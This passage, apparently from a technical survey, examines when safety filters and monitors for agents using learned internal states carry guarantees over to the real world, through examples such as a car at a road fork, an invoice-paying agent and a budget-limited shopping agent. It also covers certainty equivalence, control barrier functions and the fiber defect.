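Another view is that agents don't need knowledge to act, only a high enough probability. Lewis concedes something similar about jurors. He says that how strongly they should believe the defendant is guilty, and whether they should convict, matter more than whether anyone can truly say that they know. Bajcsy and Fisac expect systems based on learned models to have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for very rare disasters.

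The principle then needs a probabilistic version. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who have to act together: when Alice acts, Bob must act too with a probability of at least 95%. Each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages. Bob acts if he receives at least one, which has a probability of 99%, and he sends a reply to say whether he will act. Alice later acts whatever she hears from him.

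| Reply that Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob will act |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 89.1% | 100% |
| None | 10% | 99% |
| "No" | 0.9% | 0% |

The protocol meets the requirement, but in nine of every thousand cases in which Alice acts, she is certain that Bob won't. Her average belief when she acts is 0.891 × 100% + 0.1 × 99% + 0.009 × 0% = 99%, which equals the protocol's success rate. Zamir and Moses prove that these two numbers are always equal, given an independence condition that they expect to hold in most practical cases. So an agent with a high success rate must usually have a strong belief when it acts. At a success rate of 99%, its belief is at least 90% in at least 90% of those cases.

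A limit on the overall failure rate therefore doesn't prevent an agent from acting when its internal state implies that it will fail. Designers can prevent this by requiring a high probability of success, given the agent's internal state, every time it acts. If Alice didn't act after a "no", Bob would join her in 99.9% of the cases in which she acts.

### The lottery paradox

The lottery paradox, which Lewis traces to Kyburg (1961) and Hempel (1962), is the standard objection to letting an agent treat any sufficiently probable claim as true. In a fair lottery with many tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose. Someone who accepts every sufficiently probable claim therefore accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows to be false.

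An agent that pays bills could make the same mistake. Suppose it has invoices from 1,000 suppliers and a reliable warning that a thief has replaced the bank details on exactly one of them. Each invoice has a 99.9% chance of being genuine. If the agent accepts any claim with a probability above 99%, it accepts that each invoice is genuine and concludes that it can pay them all in one batch, which is certain to include a payment to the thief. The agent accepted each claim on good evidence, but no state consistent with the warning makes all 1,000 claims true.

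Kyburg rejected the inference from the separate claims to their conjunction. The agent may accept that each invoice is genuine but not that all of them are. This stops it from paying them as a batch, but if it approves the payments one by one, it will still have paid the thief by the end, because the risk adds up with each payment.

Lewis responds that nobody knows that a given ticket will lose, whatever the odds. One ticket actually wins, so nobody may ignore that possibility or the closely similar ones in which other tickets win. For the same reason, the agent doesn't know that any particular invoice is genuine, and an agent that has to be safe in every consistent state can't pay any of them until it has checked the bank details.

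This reasoning is hard to limit. Some radar somewhere will give a false reading today, and the possibility that this car's radar is giving one resembles that error. Lewis's rules normally allow people to assume that perception is working, but resemblance to an actual error can override this. Whether it does here depends on how salient the resemblance is, and a designer can't easily write that into a specification.

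A third response is to weigh probabilities against losses instead of accepting claims outright. If a $20 invoice is 99.9% likely to be genuine, the expected loss from paying it unchecked is 2 cents. For a $50,000 invoice, the expected loss is $50, and a phone call to the supplier is worth making. The probability is the same in both cases, so no fixed probability threshold could justify paying the first invoice unchecked and checking the second. The agent can make this calculation only if its decoder returns the probability, which a single estimate of "genuine" omits.

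## When is a single estimate enough?

Suppose the sign at the fork names the closed branch, signs are never wrong, and nobody moves the barrier. An agent that has read the sign and remembers it then has only one state in its consistent set. The decoder can return that state without losing anything, and single-estimate safety and all-states safety coincide. They also coincide, or nearly do, in some cases where several states remain possible.

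### When only one state is possible

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, study the block Markov decision process, a model of a world with a small number of hidden states. Each state can produce a huge number of observations, such as all the photographs a camera could take of one room, but each observation can come from only one state. A perfect decoder therefore exists, even if the sensor is noisy, as long as the noise never makes one state look like another.

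The agent can learn this decoder without seeing the hidden states. A model learns to predict, from each observation, which state and action came before it, with the states the agent has already decoded serving as labels. As with the decoder that returns one number for each branch of the fork, training with squared error makes the model output the probability of each pair. All observations of one room give the same probabilities, so the agent groups them into one state. The method can't separate two rooms that the agent reaches from the same places by the same actions in the same proportions, even if their photographs differ. Du and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and it can't happen if each action has only one possible outcome.

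They concede that the requirement of one state per observation "appears severe", but say that efficient learning needs it if the reward can depend on the hidden state in any way. The shopping agent's world doesn't meet it, since the same page outline appears whether the user has $1,900 or $2,300. Whether the requirement is met also depends on which states the designers list. If they list only "left closed" and "right closed", a clear photograph of the barrier determines the state, but the list leaves out black ice. Finally, the encoder has to preserve what the observation shows, and the world model in the maze experiment didn't.

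### When the differences don't affect safety

An agent may not know whether the barrier is red or white. At least two states are then consistent with what it knows, but it can plan with either color.

Mootz and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an encoder that keeps only $x_1$. If the safety margin is $1 - x_1$, all states with the same internal state have the same margin, so the fiber defect is zero and $x_2$ can take any value. If the margin is instead $1 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$, states with the same internal state can have different margins. When $x_1$ is 0.5, for example, the margin is 0.5 if $x_2$ is 0 and −1.5 if $x_2$ is 4. The encoder therefore has to keep enough information to determine the margin, but it need not keep the whole state.

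Equal margins at one moment don't guarantee equal margins later. Mootz and colleagues also consider dynamics in which $x_2$ pushes $x_1$ up or down. Two states with the same $x_1$ but different $x_2$ then have the same margin $1 - x_1$ now and different margins a moment later. Similarly, a car can be equally far from a barrier on a dry road and an icy one, but it needs much longer to stop on ice. The designer has to show that world states sharing an internal state have equal margins now and after every sequence of actions. The two states at the fork, $s_L$ and $s_R$, fail this test because steering left is safe in one and causes a crash in the other.

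The decoder must also return one of the consistent states, or at least a state with the same margins. The mean doesn't always qualify, as the false alarm after the fork showed.

### When the error is small and has a known bound

Suppose the estimate $\hat{s}$ is never further than $\varepsilon$ from the true state $s$. The designer also needs the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the safety margin, which is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the state. Then

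$$|\ell_F(s) - \ell_F(\hat{s})| \;\le\; L\,\|s - \hat{s}\| \;\le\; L\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_F(s) \;\ge\; \ell_F(\hat{s}) - L\varepsilon .$$

If the estimated margin is at least $L\varepsilon$, the margin is at least zero in every state within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. For the distance to a wall, $L$ is 1, because a car that moves 0.5 m gets at most 0.5 m closer. If the estimate can be off by up to 0.5 m, the agent should therefore keep an estimated margin of at least 0.5 m.

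The constant can be much larger than 1. If the margin is the distance left after braking, it also depends on speed. The car at the fork needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s but 42 m from 20.5 m/s, so an error of 0.5 m/s in speed reduces the margin by about 2 m.

When the consistent set is a short interval, a single estimate with an error bound can describe it without losing any information. After two seconds, the agent in the lorry example knows that the lorry is 60 to 64 m away. An estimate of 62 m with an error bound of 2 m gives a worst case of 60 m, which is the nearest possible distance.

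A safety filter also has to preserve the margin as the agent moves. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, a safety margin $h$ that the controller can always keep from shrinking too fast. In a simple version, $h$ may shrink at a rate of at most $h$ per second. If $h$ is the distance to a wall, a robot 2 m away may approach at up to 2 m/s and a robot 0.5 m away at up to 0.5 m/s, so neither hits the wall.

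Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted this condition to estimates. In simplified notation, an action $a$ has to satisfy

$$\dot{h}(\hat{s}, a) + \alpha(h(\hat{s})) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2 + L_3\|a\|\big).$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha(h)$ is the rate at which it may shrink, which was $h$ in the example. The constants measure how much three quantities can vary with the state: the margin's drift without any action ($L_1$), the permitted rate ($L_2$) and the effect of the action ($L_3$). If an action's effect depends on the state, an agent that is unsure of the state is also unsure what the action will do, and this uncertainty grows with the size of the action, $\|a\|$. For the robot, $L_1$ and $L_3$ are zero and $L_2$ is 1. With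 an error of up to 0.5 m, its speed limit becomes the estimated distance minus 0.5 m. It stops at an estimated 0.5 m from the wall, where the true distance is between 0 and 1 m.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the idea on a Segway. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from the origin, with its position estimated from an onboard camera. They used motion-capture recordings to set the error bound at 0.4 m. When the filter treated the estimate as the truth, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway crossed it after 6.7 s. With the measurement-robust filter, both stayed behind the line. The paper reports only this scenario.

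The method depends on the bound on the decoder's error, which is hard to establish for a learned decoder. In one simulation, Dean and colleagues trained a decoder on 800 labelled camera images and gave the robust filter a bound of 0.2. The largest error on that run was 0.201, so the theorem didn't strictly apply, although the simulated Segway stayed safe. They point out that the bound has to hold at every state, whereas analyses of machine learning usually concern the average error. In their model of the error, one part shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples near a state, so halving that part takes four times as many examples. They advise designers to collect the most data where the filter tolerates the least error.

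Dean and colleagues also assume that the measurement determines the state, so that all the error comes from an imperfect decoder. This assumption excludes hazards that the camera can't detect, such as black ice.

### When two possibilities are far apart

At the fork, a ball has the same drawback as a box. A ball that contains both possible barrier positions, 2 m left and 2 m right of the centre line, also contains every position in between.

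This can rule out the only safe action. Suppose road crews remove the traffic island, so a car can also drive straight on. The barrier is 1 m wide, which leaves a 3 m gap between its two possible positions. A car 1.8 m wide can pass through with 0.6 m on each side. An agent that keeps the two positions as a set can tell that this route is safe in both cases. An agent that keeps the ball has to allow for a barrier in the middle of the gap, so it rejects the route. Choosing −2 m as the estimate doesn't help, because the error bound is then 4 m and the ball reaches from −6 m to 2 m, which still covers the gap.

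A large ball can also leave the agent without any acceptable action. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give an example with a single number $x$ that moves away from zero unless the controller pushes it back:

$$\dot{x} = x + u, \qquad h(x) = 1 - x^2 .$$

The input $u$ is the push, and the system is safe while $x$ is between −1 and 1. Suppose the estimate of $x$ is 0, where the safety margin is largest, but the error can be as large as 0.8. The barrier condition requires $u$ to be at most −0.575 if $x$ is 0.8 and at least 0.575 if $x$ is −0.8, so no input works for both. If the error were at most 0.5, the controller could leave $u$ at zero.

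In a second example, they simulated a controller that satisfied the barrier condition in every consistent state for as long as it could. From several starting points, the system still reached a region where no single input satisfied the condition in all those states. They prove that a suitable input always exists if increasing the input never raises the margin in one safe state while lowering it in another. Braking for a lorry ahead meets this requirement, because braking harder helps whether the lorry is near or far, but steering at the fork doesn't. For some systems, they propose keeping the state inside a smaller region where the input always works in the same direction. The theorem assumes the input can be any size, so a car also needs brakes strong enough for the nearest possible lorry.

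The same three researchers had earlier looked for a filter that doesn't need the error bound in advance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds a safety term that depends on how strongly the action affects the margin. The system stays in its original safe set if the error is small, and may leave it by a limited amount if the error is somewhat larger. To keep the system from hitting a wall, the designers therefore have to draw the set's boundary some distance in front of it.

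### When the estimate is the worst case

An estimate can be far from the truth and still be adequate if it errs on the side of caution. For the agent behind the lorry, the shortest consistent distance is the worst case whatever the agent does, and a braking plan that works at 60 m also works at 64 m. For the shopping agent, the lowest possible balance is the worst case for every purchase. The designer can use these estimates without a probability or an error bound, but has to know the worst-case end of the range.

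If several variables matter, the designer can combine the worst value of each, such as the nearest distance and the highest closing speed. Even if no consistent state has both values, a braking plan that is safe for the combination is safe for every consistent state, though it may be more cautious than necessary.

The approach fails if the worst state depends on the action. For a drone inside a gate, the highest position consistent with the internal state is the worst one if the drone climbs, and the lowest is the worst if it descends. At the fork, the worst state also depends on the car's plan. A decoder can handle this if it receives the proposed plan along with the internal state. It then returns a different state for each plan, and the filter correctly rejects both branches of the fork when no further information will arrive.

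### Certainty equivalence

Control engineers have a well-known result that seems to justify a single estimate much more generally. It applies to linear systems,

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t, \qquad o_t = C s_t + v_t ,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are known matrices and the noise terms $w_t$ and $v_t$ follow bell curves. The designer wants to minimise the expected total of a quadratic cost, $s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t$, which penalises large deviations and large actions. If the agent could see the state, the best action would be $-K_t s_t$ for some matrix $K_t$. If it can't, the best action is $-K_t \hat{s}_t$, with the same $K_t$ and the mean of the possible states as $\hat{s}_t$. This is certainty equivalence: the agent acts optimally by treating the estimate as the truth.

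A single step shows why. Suppose the agent wants to bring a cart to position 0, and the cost is $(s+a)^2 + a^2$, where $a$ is the distance it moves the cart. If the possible positions have mean $\hat{s}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected cost is

$$(\hat{s} + a)^2 + \sigma^2 + a^2 .$$

The best move is $-\hat{s}/2$, just as it would be $-s/2$ if the agent could see $s$. The variance adds the same amount to the cost whatever the agent does. This remains true over many steps in a linear system because the agent can subtract the known effect of its own actions from what it observes, so those actions don't affect how uncertain it will be later.

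A single estimate is not enough when the agent must satisfy a hard constraint. Suppose a car must stay within 2 m of the centre line, and its estimated position is 1.9 m from it. If the standard deviation is 0.05 m, the chance that the car is already over the limit is about 2%. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the chance is 42%. A certainty-equivalent controller acts the same way in both cases because it uses only the estimated position.

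When the penalty is quadratic, an agent can act on the mean of its possible states even if those states are far apart. If a cart is equally likely to be 2 m left or 2 m right of its target, leaving it alone gives a lower average penalty than moving it 2 m either way, for the same reason that squared error favours the mean in training. At the fork, however, there is no compromise between the branches, and the agent's actions can affect what it will learn, which they can't do in the linear case.

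Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, confirm that the certainty equivalence principle doesn't give optimal policies for nonlinear systems in general. They derive limits on how much worse than optimal its policies can be when the costs and dynamics are smooth. The cost of a collision isn't smooth, since it jumps when the car touches the barrier. In problems with constraints, the principle may still hold in part of the state space, and *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) gives an algorithm that finds such regions.

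### The minimax version

Peter Whittle developed a form of certainty equivalence in the 1980s for controllers that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard developed one for controllers that guard against the worst case. The controller still acts as if one state were true, but it chooses that state differently:

$$\hat{s}_t = \arg\max_{s}\ \big[\, \rho_t(s) + V_t(s) \,\big].$$

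The first term, $\rho_t(s)$, is the worst cost so far over all histories that fit the data and end in state $s$. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) calls it the worst-case history and notes that the computation generally grows with time. The second term, $V_t(s)$, is the worst future cost from $s$ for a controller that can see the state.

The estimate now depends on the cost. In many of these problems, the cost function subtracts a penalty for large disturbances, so a state that fits the data badly gets a low $\rho_t$. Suppose the best-fitting position is 1 m from the centre of the lane, with $\rho_t(s) = -4(s-1)^2$, and the future cost is $q s^2$. Their sum is largest at $s = 4/(4-q)$, so the controller acts as if the car were 1.33 m from the centre when $q$ is 1 and 2 m away when $q$ is 2. The mean estimate would be the same for both costs. If $q$ is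 4 or more, the sum has no maximum, and the method gives no guarantee.

Safety depends on the worst single moment, not on a total over time. For objectives of this kind, according to *Worst-case Guarantees for Remote Estimation of an Uncertain Source* (2019), the controller needs only the set of possible states, as in the game over sets, and not a number for each state's past.

The minimax principle requires a single worst state at each moment. At the fork, $s_L$ and $s_R$ tie for worst because both fit the data equally well and $V_t$, which assumes that the controller will see the barrier from now on, is the same for both. Acting on either state there is no safer than acting on any other single estimate.

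When the possibilities are separate, a controller may still be able to act on a single estimate if it can recover from a wrong guess. According to *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), Vinnicombe built such a controller for one-variable systems whose parameters have unknown signs. The controller isn't optimal, but where no hard limit applies, it can observe how the system responds and correct itself. The car at the fork can't recover this way, because it learns which branch was closed only when it hits the barrier.

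| Basis for using one estimate | What the designer has to show |
|---|---|
| Only one state is possible | No two reachable states share an internal state, and the decoder returns the right one |
| The differences don't affect safety | States with the same internal state have equal margins now and after any sequence of actions |
| Error bound plus margin | The bound holds at every reachable state, the Lipschitz constant is correct, and one action works for the whole ball |
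| Worst-case estimate | No consistent state is worse for the plan, now or later |
| Standard certainty equivalence | The system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and no hard constraint applies |
| Minimax certainty equivalence | The cost expresses the harm, and a single state is the worst at every moment |

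## What does a guarantee proved on the internal state say about the world?

An agent's policy and safety filter both use the internal state $z$, so engineers usually prove their guarantees about $z$ too. A proof that certain values of $z$ never occur doesn't by itself imply that the car misses the barrier. That also requires an argument connecting $z$ to the world state $s$, and published theorems differ in how much of this argument they include.

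### From inferred failures to real ones

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that an agent whose starting internal state $z_0$ passes the monitor's check never enters the inferred failure set $\hat{F}$, the set of internal states in which the system may be in failure.

Suppose that, from $z_t$ onwards, the fallback policy can keep the agent out of $\hat{F}$ indefinitely. The filter lets a proposed action through only if the monitor predicts that the fallback will still be able to do this afterwards. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the fallback's own action, which also preserves this ability. Either way, the fallback can keep the agent out of $\hat{F}$ from $z_{t+1}$ onwards, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. Even a poor fallback policy is enough, although the filter then has to intervene more often. But the monitor must predict accurately, and the user must behave within the assumed bounds.

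No world state appears anywhere in this argument. To conclude that the world never enters the true failure set $F$, designers have to add two conditions. One is containment: the consistent set always contains the true state, so $s_t \in S(z_t)$. The other is flagging: $\hat{F}$ includes every internal state that has a failing consistent state. Then

$$z_t \notin \hat{F} \;\Rightarrow\; S(z_t) \cap F = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; s_t \notin F .$$

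Flagging justifies the first arrow, and containment justifies the second. If a failure can also depend on the user's state of mind, containment has to cover the set of possible mental states too.

If $S(z)$ is the full set of reachable states that lead to $z$, containment holds automatically, but flagging is harder because the designer has to find out which states those are. If an algorithm or a network computes $S(z)$ instead, the designer has to show containment, and flagging only requires comparing $S(z)$ with $F$.

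Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could specify some failures by asking a language model. In their example, a user whose parents weren't home had followed a chatbot's instructions to cover a bowl of popcorn kernels with a plate and microwave it for about four minutes. They asked GPT-4 whether it was possible that the user had been harmed. It answered that there was a potential for harm, since the bowl might not be microwave-safe and steam might build up under the plate. Asking about possible harm is right for flagging, but the answer must also include every possible harm, and Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal.

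### Where the argument breaks for a single estimate

Pandya and colleagues use a single estimate, so $\hat{F}$ contains exactly the internal states whose decoded state is a failure. The filter theorem also applies here and guarantees that $\mathcal{D}(z_t) \notin F$. Inferring $s_t \notin F$ from this is valid only if the estimate and the true state are either both failures or both safe, and the construction does not ensure this.

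The flagging condition fails even if the decoder always returns one of the consistent states. When an internal state has a safe estimate but is also consistent with a failing state, $\hat{F}$ does not include it.

Suppose the shopping agent estimates the user's balance at $2,300, and the true balance, which it never sees, is $2,050. It buys goods for $100 and then for $150. The estimate falls to $2,200 and then $2,050, staying above the $2,000 cost of living. When the agent proposes to spend another $60, the filter blocks the purchase because the estimate would fall to $1,990. The filter has kept the estimate above $2,000, as the theorem guarantees, but the true balance is $1,800, which is $200 less than the user needs to cover the cost of living.

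Flagging would have stopped this at the start. The lowest balance consistent with the agent's information was $1,900, so $z_0$ already belonged in $\hat{F}$, and the theorem would have guaranteed nothing until the agent had checked the account.

The set-valued condition in Pandya and colleagues' footnote, $\mathcal{D}(z_\tau) \cap F = \varnothing$, again flags any state in $F$ that the decoder returns. It guarantees that the true state is outside $F$ only if the decoder's set contains that state. If a decoder returns nine of ten possible states but omits the true one, the condition can hold while the user runs out of money.

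### Removing every internal state that could hide a failure

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when a result proved about a latent model also holds for the full system. In its setup, an encoder compresses the world state into $z$, a latent model predicts how $z$ changes, and a controller chooses actions from $z$ alone. The latent model is small enough for standard methods of proof.

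They begin with the failures in the world. They pass every failing world state through the encoder and remove all the internal states that come out. What remains is the induced latent safe set:

$$Z_{\text{safe}} = \{\, z : \text{no } s \in F \text{ has } \Phi(s) = z \,\},$$

where $\Phi$ is, as before, the map from world states to internal states. An internal state belongs to this set exactly when its whole fiber is free of failures.

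This is all-states safety with the fiber in place of the consistent set. It can be stricter, because a single failing state on the fiber excludes $z$ even if the world could never reach that state. But containment holds automatically, because the encoder is a fixed function and the true state is therefore always on the fiber of its own internal state.

The induced safe set can be empty. If the shopping agent's encoder reads only the page outline, each outline is compatible with every possible balance, including those below $2,000. The construction then removes every internal state, so a theorem that starts from this set guarantees nothing.

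### What an imperfect latent model costs

Even if the induced safe set is large, the latent model may predict the motion of $z$ wrongly. Lutkus and colleagues bound this error by $\gamma$, the largest gap between the true rate of change of $z$ and the rate the latent model predicts. Like the bound on a decoder's error, this bound has to hold at every state in the region of interest.

Let $c(z)$ be a barrier function on the internal state. On the latent model, the controller keeps it from shrinking faster than $\alpha c$ per second. In reality, $z$ can also move in ways the model didn't predict, at a rate of up to $\gamma$. If $c$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in $z$, this extra motion can lower $c$ at a rate of up to $L\gamma$, so

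$$\dot{c} \;\ge\; -\alpha c - L\gamma .$$

The barrier can therefore fall below zero, but no further than $-L\gamma/\alpha$, where the right-hand side is zero. If the induced safe set contains every internal state with $c(z) \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$, and the system starts in one of them, the world never enters $F$. Lutkus and colleagues prove the same result for an error that they measure in the world by mapping the latent model's predicted motion back and comparing it with the true motion.

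Two simulated vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart illustrate the theorem. The encoder keeps three of the six numbers that describe the vehicles: their relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance can push the controlled vehicle at up to 1 unit per second, so $\gamma$ is 1. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the margin is 0.5, so the barrier is designed to keep the vehicles 5 units apart. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles towards each other at full strength, yet the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other.

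The compression does no harm in this example because the distance depends only on the relative position. The distance is the same for every state on a fiber, so each fiber is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The researchers also chose the encoder by hand and knew the size of the disturbance. For a learned cart-pole encoder, they estimated the constants on a grid, which they note isn't a rigorous verification.

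They prove a similar theorem for stability, where the aim is to bring a system back to rest. It shows that $z$ ends up close to its resting value, but the world may not, because it can move along a fiber without changing $z$. In their cart-pole simulation the whole system did come to rest, which their theory doesn't explain.

### A failure that no monitor can notice

Mootz and colleagues study what happens when the world moves along a fiber, so that its state changes but the agent's internal state doesn't. They call a function $c(z)$ a safety certificate if it never overstates the true margin, so $c(\Phi(s)) \le \ell_F(s)$ for every reachable $s$. A certificate has the same value for every state in a fiber, so that value can't exceed the smallest true margin among the fiber's reachable states.

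Their example is the system with two coordinates again, now with its dynamics and an action $u$:

$$\dot{x}_1 = u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = b\,x_1 - a\,x_2 .$$

As before, $z = x_1$, and the safety margin is $1 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$. Differences in the hidden variable $x_2$ die out if $a$ is positive and grow if $a$ is negative. The latent model predicts $\dot{z} = u$, which is exactly right, so $\gamma$ is zero.

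Take $a = -1$ and two runs that both start with $x_1 = 0$. In one run $x_2$ starts at 0 and stays there, and in the other it starts at 0.1. The controller takes no action in either run.

| Time | $z$ in both runs | Margin if $x_2$ starts at 0 | Margin if $x_2$ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 s | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 s | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 6 s | 0 | 1 | −19.17 |

The barrier $1 - z$ stays at 1 throughout both runs because $z$ stays at 0. No other function of $z$ can be a certificate either. Its value at $z = 0$ would have to be no higher than the margin at every time in the second run, and that margin falls without limit.

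A monitor computes its output from the internal states and actions so far. These are identical in the two runs, as in the pair of cart-pole runs, so the monitor raises an alarm in both or in neither.

This example doesn't contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every fiber contains a failure, because a large enough $x_2$ makes the margin negative whatever $x_1$ is. The induced safe set is therefore empty, and the theorem doesn't apply. But a designer who checked only the latent-model error would conclude that the guarantee carries over to the world without loss.

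The impossibility depends on three properties together: the hidden variable does not affect $z$, it grows, and the margin falls without limit as it grows. Removing any one of them helps.

Suppose that $x_2$ has a small effect on $x_1$, so that $\dot{x}_1 = u + 0.1\,x_2$. The agent can then compute the hidden variable as $x_2 = (\dot{z} - u)/0.1$, but the result is sensitive to noise, since an error of 0.05 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 0.5 in $x_2$.

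If harm instead levels off, so that the margin is $1 - x_1 - 0.5\tanh(x_2)$, then the margin is always at least $0.5 - x_1$, because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1. So $0.5 - z$ is a certificate, and a filter that keeps $z$ at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe even though $x_2$ is still hidden and growing.

However, a certificate may exist without being useful. If the margin never falls below −1,000, the constant −1,000 satisfies the definition, but a filter that relied on it could never approve anything. In practice, the designer needs to know how far the margin can vary along a fiber.

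### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

Mootz and colleagues measure this variation with the fiber defect. The designer chooses a reference state $s_z$ in each consistent set, and the defect is the largest drop in margin from the reference to any other member:

$$\Delta(z) = \sup_{s \in S(z)} \big[\, \ell_F(s_z) - \ell_F(s) \,\big].$$

If the reference is the decoder's single estimate, the defect is the largest amount by which that estimate can overstate safety. For the shopping agent, with an estimate of $2,300 and a lowest possible balance of $1,900, the defect is $400. States safer than the reference don't add to it.

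Their transfer bound combines the defect with the latent-model error. It needs a barrier $c$ that the controller enforces on the latent model, as in Lutkus and colleagues' theorem, and a limit $\bar{\Delta}$ on the defect over all reachable internal states. The barrier must also be calibrated, meaning that $c(z)$ is never above the margin of the reference state. Then, at every time $t$,

$$\ell_F(s_t) \;\ge\; c(z_t) - \Delta(z_t) \;\ge\; -\Big( \frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar{\Delta} \Big).$$

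The left-hand inequality holds because the true state is on the fiber of $z_t$, so its margin is at most $\Delta(z_t)$ below the reference's. The reference's margin is at least $c(z_t)$. The right-hand inequality holds because the barrier also cannot fall below $-L\gamma/\alpha$.

More accurate prediction reduces $L\gamma/\alpha$ but does not change the defect. Better sensors don't change it either if the encoder stays the same, although they would shrink the box of estimation error that Wu and colleagues pass through their encoder. To reduce the defect, the designer has to change what the encoder retains or keep the system in a region where the hidden variables vary less.

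The final lower limit in the bound is negative, so by itself it only restricts how far into failure the system can go. To ensure safety, the filter has to enforce a barrier that is lower by $L\gamma/\alpha + \bar{\Delta}$. If it can, and the system starts with $c(z_0) \ge \bar{\Delta}$, the true margin never becomes negative. But the designer has to verify again that the controller can hold the tighter boundary, because a car that can always stop at the barrier can't necessarily always stop 10 m before it.

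In one example from the two-variable system, Mootz and colleagues set $b = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, which makes the hidden variable $x_2$ stable. The controller takes no action, $x_1$ stays at 0.5, and $x_2$ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier $1 - z$ is 0.5, which is also the margin at the reference state, where $x_2 = 0$. From any starting point, $x_2$ moves towards $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so it never exceeds 0.8. The defect is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the guaranteed margin is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. The bound is tight in this case, because the system has exactly this margin when $x_2$ starts at 0.8.

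$x_2$ settles at $0.5/a$, which rises as $a$ gets smaller. Once $a$ is below 0.625, this value exceeds the starting range and determines the defect.

| $a$ | Barrier value | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Fiber defect | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | none | infinite | none |

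The barrier value is the same in every row, but the real system can fail in every row below the second. At $a = 0.25$, a filter could still help by keeping $x_1$ lower. If it held $x_1$ at one third, $x_2$ would settle at 4/3, and the margin would be $1 - 1/3 - 2/3 = 0$.

A designer has to know which states are reachable to compute the defect exactly. Mootz and colleagues also give a limit that needs less information. If differences in the hidden part of the state shrink at a rate of at least $a$, the hidden part starts within $V_0$ of zero, and the rest of the system pushes it at a rate of at most $\kappa$, then it stays within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero. In the worked case this is $0.8 + 0.5/0.8 = 1.425$. Two states on a fiber can then differ by up to 2.85, which limits the defect to 1.425, while the true defect is 0.4. A designer who relied on the general limit would get a guaranteed margin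 of −0.925, even though the system is always safe.

### Hidden directions must die out or not matter

Mootz and colleagues find an exact dividing line for linear systems under three conditions: the margin is a linear function of the state plus a constant, the part of the state that affects $z$ stays bounded, and no hidden direction is exactly on the border between growing and dying out. Under these conditions, a system is safety-detectable if the margin doesn't depend on any hidden direction that grows. The defect is then finite, and every calibrated barrier carries over to the world with a finite margin. If a system isn't safety-detectable, no continuous certificate exists.

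The second half follows from comparing three runs. The first has a margin that stays below some ceiling, and the other two start a tiny distance to either side of it along a hidden, growing direction. All three have the same $z$ at every moment, so the agent takes the same actions in each, and the distance between them grows. If the margin depends on this direction, it rises in one neighbour and falls in the other, ending far below the margin of the first run. No single value of $c(z)$ is low enough to cover this. A policy that remembers the whole history of $z$ has the same problem, because that history is identical in all three runs.

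Safety-detectability is weaker than ordinary detectability, which allows no hidden differences that persist. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller that sees only $z$ can stabilise a linear system if and only if the system is detectable through the encoder. Avoiding failure requires less, because a hidden quantity may grow for ever as long as no harm depends on it. Given the matrices that describe the system, the designer can test for safety-detectability before training any policy or barrier.

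In *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) show what happens when an encoder drops a growing direction that does matter. They simulated a flexible 20-section arm that has to balance upright and can lose its balance through one bending motion. They trained one encoder and latent model only to predict future internal states, with a loss term that kept those states spread out. They trained a second pair to also reconstruct the arm's full state over many steps.

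The controller designed on the reconstructing model brought the arm upright from a position with sections bent by up to 122° and the tip 70 cm to the side. With the prediction-only model, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 s. Near the upright position, that model contained only motions that die out, so the controller had nothing to correct.

They prove for linear systems that this can happen however many steps ahead the prediction-only model learns to predict. Reconstruction over a long enough horizon rules it out, provided the internal state has enough dimensions for every direction that doesn't decay. Reconstruction over a single step isn't enough, because in some of the systems they construct, every controller that stabilises the single-step model fails on the real system. These results assume that the encoder receives the full state in training and in use, so they don't cover information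 that a camera fails to capture.

### Sixty encoders for a cart and pole

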